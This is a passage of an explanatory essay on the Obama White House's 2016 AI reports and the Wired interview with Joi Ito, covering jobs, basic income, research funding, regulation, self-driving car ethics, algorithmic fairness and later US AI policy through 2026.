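The White House economists expected most displaced people to find other jobs. A box in the December report, titled "The End of Work?", discusses the possibility that they won't. Earlier machines replaced muscle or sped up calculation, and people moved to tasks that needed intelligence. If machines supply the intelligence too, there may be few tasks left that people do better, and society might need a way other than wages to distribute income. The box also describes a less extreme outcome, "superstar-biased" change, in which most of the gains go to a tiny group because digital markets tend to have only one or two winners.

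Even if machines were better than people at everything, people could still have plenty of work. As long as computing power is scarce, its owners earn the most by using it where machines have the largest advantage, which leaves other tasks to people. But those tasks could pay too little to live on. If a machine can do a task for $3 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a person $15 for it, and the machine keeps getting cheaper.

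Some work might escape this. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that people want more human contact as they get richer, and will pay for live music, personal trainers and human caregivers. That seems plausible, but caregivers' pay would still depend on how widely the gains from AI were spread, because their customers need money to hire them.

The economists called the end of work speculative and thought the most plausible result of more AI was higher wages and more leisure for a wide range of workers. Obama went further, calling it "indisputable" that AI would weaken the link between "how much you work and how much you make", since computers would do much of the work.

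Obama's claim that AI will further weaken the link between how much people work and how much they earn is disputable, and some of the evidence against it came from his own staff. The share of income going to the bottom 90 percent of American households had fallen from two-thirds in the late 1970s to about half, a decline that began long before the recent surge in AI. Other rich countries adopted much the same technology but saw smaller increases in inequality. The staff concluded that wages also depend on schools, unions, minimum wages and other policies, so a government has some choice about how far the link weakens.

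### Training and the safety net

The December report recommends three strategies: invest in AI, educate and train people for the jobs it creates, and help workers through the transition while strengthening their bargaining power. It presents most of these measures as worthwhile with or without AI. The October report makes a similar argument about superintelligence. In both cases, the government could act without first settling how large the effect would be.

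Investment came first because the economists worried about too little automation as well as too much. American productivity growth had fallen from 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 to 1 percent in the decade after 2005. Jason Furman, the CEA's chair, had said his biggest worry about AI was that there was too little of it.

The training plans were small for the problem described. The largest federal program trained about 175,000 people a year, so it would need more than 12 years to retrain 2.2 million drivers, even if it trained nobody else. According to the report, the United States would have to increase its spending from $3 billion to $18 billion a year to match Germany's as a share of the economy. At $6,000 a person, the extra $15 billion would train another 2.5 million people annually.

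It is also hard to train people for jobs that will be safe from AI, because that requires guessing which jobs will last. The administration wanted computer science courses in every school, and its TechHire program prepared people for entry-level technology jobs. Coding later became one of the first kinds of office work that AI did well, though a student who learned to program in 2016 still had years to profit from it.

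Fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received unemployment insurance in 2016. The Obama administration wanted to guarantee 26 weeks of benefits in every state and add up to 52 weeks in states with heavy job losses. It also proposed wage insurance, which would replace up to half of the lost pay when a displaced worker took a lower-paying job. For example, a driver whose pay fell from $20 an hour to $15 would get up to $2.50 an hour. Long-serving workers had the most to gain, because people with more than 20 years in their old job earned nearly a quarter less in the next one.

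For a much larger shock, the report offers only a "more aggressive policy response", which could include job creation programs and a stronger safety net. It doesn't specify how many jobs would have to be lost before the government acted.

### Basic income

Ito brought up universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. He pointed to academia and the arts, where people have a purpose "that isn't tied directly to money". Obama replied that there would be a debate "over the next 10 or 20 years" about whether a universal income was the right model and whether most people would accept it.

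BIEN called this perhaps Obama's most sympathetic comment on basic income so far. When Bloomberg Businessweek asked him about the idea in June 2016, he talked about updating the social compact but did not take a side, as BIEN (2016) reported. Splinter's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life* described the Wired interview as alluding to basic income without endorsing it. That reading is better, because Obama spent more of his answer on teachers, nurses, caregivers and stay-at-home parents, whose work he thought the country undervalued. Paying them more would keep income tied to work, unlike a basic income.

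Obama's economists opposed replacing the existing safety net with a basic income. The December report reprints part of a speech in which Furman argued that automation would not make most people unemployable. He expected workers to lack the skills for the new jobs or fail to find them, and thought training and job-search help would address that directly. He did not want a policy premised on "giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed".

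Furman's argument is strong if there are enough good jobs to train people for, but otherwise training only changes who gets those jobs. His objection also applies mainly to plans that would pay for a basic income by abolishing programs such as food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. A smaller payment on top of those programs would not take anything away from the poor, though taxpayers would have to fund it.

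Obama has continued to discuss income without work. In November 2023 he told The Verge that AI might require people to "think about jobs and the economy differently". Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs* lists the length of the workweek and the American practice of tying health insurance to employment among the issues.

Some politicians now want to give the public a share of AI companies instead. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would own part of the major ones, and President Trump has floated a different version of public ownership, according to the Washington Examiner. The income from such a stake would rise with the companies' profits, so it would be largest if AI became very profitable but employed few people, which Furman thought unlikely. If AI made less money than investors expected, the stake would pay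 little, but fewer people would have lost their jobs to AI.

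## What government should do: research, regulation and values

In 2016 Obama was more concerned with giving the public a say in how companies and researchers built AI than with giving them a share of the profits through a public stake in AI companies. He thought public funding of research would help give them that say. ETCentric quotes him as wanting government to start with "a relatively light touch" and invest heavily in research, then become more involved as technologies matured and regulators had to fit them into existing rules.

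### Paying for research

The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015 and, by a preliminary estimate, $1.2 billion in 2016. The National Science and Technology Council wanted more federal spending, although it expected private companies to be "the main engine of progress on AI".

The White House argued that companies underinvest in basic research because they pay the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose a study costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to the company that does it and $20 million to everyone else. The country as a whole would gain $14 million, but the company would lose $6 million, so it has no reason to fund the study. Basic research also pays off slowly. Researchers told the White House that major advances in computer science had often taken 15 years or more to grow from laboratory work into a mature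 industry, and that funding for AI had dried up before, in a slump known as the "AI winter".

The council cited estimates that the best level of total US research and development spending for economic growth was two to four times the actual level. These estimates cover all fields, so they don't show that AI in particular was underfunded. For AI, the council relied on research agencies, which reported that researchers in the field could make good use of a large increase in funding. The agencies were in a position to know, but they also stood to get bigger budgets.

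Obama compared AI with the space program, which he said had cost half a percent of GDP, or about $80 billion a year in 2016 dollars. He guessed that the government was spending "probably less than a billion" on AI, a little below the council's figure. Spending $80 billion would have meant multiplying the 2016 AI budget by 67, far more than the estimates in the October report could justify. Obama seems to have meant to show how little the country was spending, not to propose that amount.

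Companies have since done more basic research than this argument would suggest. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and competitors such as OpenAI built products on it. Google's rivals benefited from research Google had paid for, as the argument predicts, but Google had still chosen to do it. This also helps explain why companies now publish less.

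The largest technology companies now each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, mostly on data centers, which is far more than the federal government's 2016 budget for AI research. The argument that companies underinvest still applies to work that few customers will pay for, but it never applied to data centers, because a company that builds one can charge for its use.

According to the October report, the Department of Labor had a research budget of $14 million, while the National Institutes of Health had more than $30 billion. The Pentagon's research agency had paid for a "digital tutor", software that taught Navy recruits to run computer systems. The recruits frequently beat Navy experts with seven to ten years of experience, on written tests and at solving real problems. A similar tutor might have helped workers without college degrees, but the Department of Labor had little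 money to find out. The council acknowledged that such tutors were expensive to develop and that the results still needed independent randomized trials.

Obama also made a political argument for public funding, saying it was necessary if people wanted AI to represent "the values of a diverse community". Funding lets the government choose which problems researchers work on and require them to share their data, but it gives the government little control over what a company later does with published findings. And if the grants go to the small group of researchers who already dominate the field, public money may not bring in many new values.

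### Adapting the rules that already exist

The council did not propose a general AI law or a new agency. It gave regulators a procedure for products that contain AI:

1. Work out which risks AI adds to the product and which it reduces.
2. If existing regulations cover those risks, check whether they already do so adequately.
3. Adapt the regulations where they fall short.
4. If the changes would raise costs or slow down useful inventions, look for a cheaper way to protect safety and fair competition.

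The first step stops regulators from looking only at new dangers. Self-driving cars might crash because of software errors, but they could also prevent crashes caused by drunk drivers. If regulators banned the cars because of the errors without considering the crashes they could prevent, more people might die.

People who responded to the White House's request for comments generally opposed broad regulation of AI research or practice "at this time". They thought the goals and structure of existing regulations were sufficient, and that car safety rules, for example, could evolve to cover self-driving cars. The council added that agencies would need technical experts in senior positions, since officials must understand a system to tell which risks it adds.

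The procedure works best when one agency is already responsible for the product. A language model may give medical advice in one conversation and write software in the next, and no existing agency oversees everything it does.

Obama's preference for a light touch early on also has a drawback. Regulators learn more about a technology by waiting, but by then companies have built businesses around it and changes are more expensive. The Federal Aviation Administration instead started with strict rules for drones. Its rule of August 2016 allowed widespread commercial flights for the first time, but only in daylight, no higher than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and never over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as evidence of safe operation accumulated. Starting with strict rules protects bystanders from early mistakes, but it slows the collection of evidence that would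 justify relaxing those rules.

### Self-driving cars

For self-driving cars, the government started with guidance. On 20 September 2016, three weeks before the Wired interview appeared, the Department of Transportation released its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. It contained a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers, a model policy for states, a review of the government's existing powers and a discussion of new ones it might seek.

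The October report explains why the safety of self-driving cars would be hard to prove. Americans drive about 100 million miles for every death on the road. If self-driving cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have a 37 percent chance of covering 100 million miles without killing anyone. They would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before the chance of doing so by luck fell to 5 percent.

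Minor crashes and near misses are much more common than deaths, so records of them would provide evidence sooner. Airlines shared such records, but carmakers had no comparable system. In Recommendation 7, the council therefore said the Department of Transportation should work with industry on sharing data.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the department that regulates cars, also wanted manufacturers to test particular skills. The 2016 policy listed 28 examples of "behavioral competencies", such as merging onto a freeway, responding to road work and yielding to emergency vehicles. NHTSA said it might turn such tests into binding standards once it had more experience.

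Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Other self-driving cars have got in the way of emergency crews. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) named both situations in 2016, but it is only now planning to identify behavioral competencies and write objective tests for them. It hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends.

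### Who decides whom a car protects

Over lunch, Obama and Ito had discussed the harder problem of what a self-driving car should do if it can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a wall and killing its passenger. Boston Magazine's *President Obama Sat Down with MIT’s Joi Ito for Wired* quotes Obama as saying, "It’s a moral decision, and who’s setting up those rules?"

The federal car policy partly addressed this question. One of its 15 points was about ethics, and NHTSA wanted manufacturers to develop their rules for such conflicts openly, with advice from regulators, drivers, passengers and "vulnerable road users". It also warned that a car may follow an ethical rule that nobody chose. For example, engineers might program a car to always brake in its lane because that is simple and usually safe. In the rare case where braking isn't enough, the car will hit whoever is in front of it, even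 if nobody at the company discussed whether it should.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, used six online surveys to test what the public wanted. The surveys ran between June and November 2015 and had 1,928 American participants in total. Rahwan worked at Ito's Media Lab.

In the first survey, 76 percent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey it averaged only 23 percent when the sacrifice would save one.

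People felt differently about their own cars. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimized deaths. Most participants wanted other people to have the kind that minimized deaths.

Economists call this a social dilemma, because each person does better by choosing selfishly, but everyone is worse off if they all do so. Governments often solve such problems by making the unselfish choice compulsory, as they do with some vaccinations. But participants in the last two surveys mostly opposed a law requiring self-driving cars to sacrifice their passengers. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

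Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the law could lead to more deaths by putting people off self-driving cars altogether. As an invented example, suppose a full switch to self-driving cars would save 20,000 lives a year, and the law would save another 100 each year. If the law delayed the switch by one year, it would take 200 years to make up for the deaths caused by the delay.

This objection is strong only if people would really refuse to buy or ride in the cars. Saying so in a survey had no consequences for the participants, who had no experience of self-driving cars. Many passengers now hire a robotaxi for a single trip instead of buying a car, and they may care more about the fare than about how the car would behave in a crash that will almost certainly never happen.

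Later findings are mixed. In *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, Sui (2023) surveyed 460 people in China and also found a large gap between how people wanted cars designed and which ones they would buy. But *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes experiments by Frank and colleagues in which most participants would sacrifice the passenger to save a pedestrian, even when they imagined being the passenger.

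Even a clear majority wouldn't settle what the rule should be. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected millions of judgments from around the world, found a strong preference for saving the young. Programming cars to follow that preference would make older people's lives count for less. The same survey of research mentions a finding that people wanted a car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this led to the best outcome. Such a rule is easy to explain and treats everyone alike, but more people would sometimes die under it.

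The government soon stopped asking manufacturers about ethics. In September 2017 the Trump administration replaced the policy with NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which had 12 safety elements and was entirely voluntary. OMB.report, a website that tracks federal paperwork, lists ethics, privacy, and registration and certification as the three elements NHTSA removed. NHTSA said in its *Overview of New Voluntary Guidance* (2017) that it had deleted "premature and burdensome items".

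The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, welcomed the change. According to its *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, the agency dropped ethics because there was no consensus on the right framework. That lack of consensus would justify not imposing a framework, but the 2016 policy had only asked manufacturers to consult people and make their choices openly, which is most useful when people disagree. Since 2017, manufacturers have had to decide how their cars behave in a crash without federal guidance on whom to consult.

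### Whose values

Ito thought the same problem affected AI in general. He complained to Obama that a "predominately male gang of kids, mostly white" was building the core of the technology. He said many of them hoped that general AI would spare them the "messy stuff like politics and society", because machines would "just figure it all out for us". According to MIT News, he wanted everyone to consider the question "how do we build societal values into AI?"

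The October report supports Ito's description, at least on gender. Women earned 18 percent of American computer science degrees, down from 37 percent in 1984, and made up 13.7 percent of participants at one of the largest AI research conferences in 2015. The council had no comparable figures on race for AI, though it considered Black and Hispanic people severely underrepresented in the field. It also said research on how a lack of diversity affects AI was limited.

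Hiring a more diverse group might not be enough, because unprejudiced programmers can build a biased system by accident. The council used an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a website trains a model to detect false names. False names are often unusual, so the model learns to flag any first name that appears only once in its data.

Suppose the data include 100 people from an ethnic minority who have 80 different first names among them. At least 60 of those people must have a name that nobody else in the group has. If nobody outside the group has these names either, the model will flag all of them as suspect, although their names are real and the data represent the population accurately.

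Diversity can still help people notice such mistakes. One photo-captioning system labeled some pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla", although it had been accurate on a high percentage of test photos overall. The council thought extensive tests on human faces, with people checking for unacceptable labels, might have prevented this. A team whose members had reason to worry about such errors might have been more likely to run those tests.

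The most serious example was a commercial tool that some judges used to score how likely defendants were to commit another crime. In May 2016, the news organization ProPublica published evidence that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The company that made the tool replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

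Both could be right. Suppose police later rearrest 60 of 100 people in one group and 30 of 100 in another. In both groups, the tool identifies 80 percent of the people who are rearrested, and 75 percent of those it labels high-risk are rearrested:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People rearrested | 60 | 30 |
| Labeled high-risk | 64 | 32 |
| Labeled high-risk and rearrested | 48 | 24 |
| Labeled high-risk but not rearrested | 16 | 8 |
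| Share of people not rearrested who were labeled high-risk | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 70 (11%) |

The label is equally reliable for both groups, but a law-abiding person in group A is more than three times as likely to get it. As long as the groups have different rearrest rates and the tool makes mistakes, no programmer can make all of these measures equal, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters most. The rearrest figures may also be misleading if police watch one group more closely.

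The council told federal agencies to "take extra care to ensure the efficacy and fairness" of systems that help make important decisions about individuals. It did not define fairness, so it left the hardest part of Ito's question to each agency. GeekWire made a similar complaint about jobs, writing that the council had "punted on a solution" by recommending another report. The White House published the jobs report ten weeks later, but published no follow-up report on fairness before Obama left office.

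### What became of the recommendations

The October report has 23 recommendations, although GeekWire reported 24. Several call only for agencies to "explore" an idea or "continue" existing work, so it is hard to tell whether anyone carried them out.

Federal support for AI research continued. The first Trump administration updated the strategic plan in 2019, and the Biden administration updated it again in 2023. Congress wrote the coordination of federal AI research into law with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The advice on fairness eventually became more specific. In 2024 the Biden administration required agencies to test AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety. The second Trump administration replaced those instructions in 2025 but still required testing for "high-impact" uses.

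Federal policy on sharing data about self-driving cars was less consistent. NHTSA removed data sharing from its guidance in 2017, then in 2021 ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

The government is still adapting existing car rules, as the council recommended. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that people will never drive. The U.S. Department of Transportation promised the first safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, published on 3 September. But Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy itself creates no binding obligations.

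General-purpose AI fits the 2016 procedure less well, and federal policy on it has changed with each president. The council had wanted companies to voluntarily update the government on their progress. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

States then began to write their own rules. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Illinois has also passed a law on the most capable models, known as frontier AI.

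These laws go beyond adapting existing regulations, because they apply to the model itself, whatever customers use it for. But they are much narrower than the broad regulation that commenters opposed in 2016. They cover only a few companies and mostly require those companies to disclose information, which regulators would need even to regulate with a light touch.

Companies that operate nationally dislike following different rules in each state. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them by executive order. The same dispute exists over self-driving cars. According to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026), a new federally funded group will develop performance standards to replace the "patchwork" of state rules, but overriding those rules would require Congress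 to act. The House's main transportation bill in 2026 did not include a bill to create a federal framework for self-driving cars.
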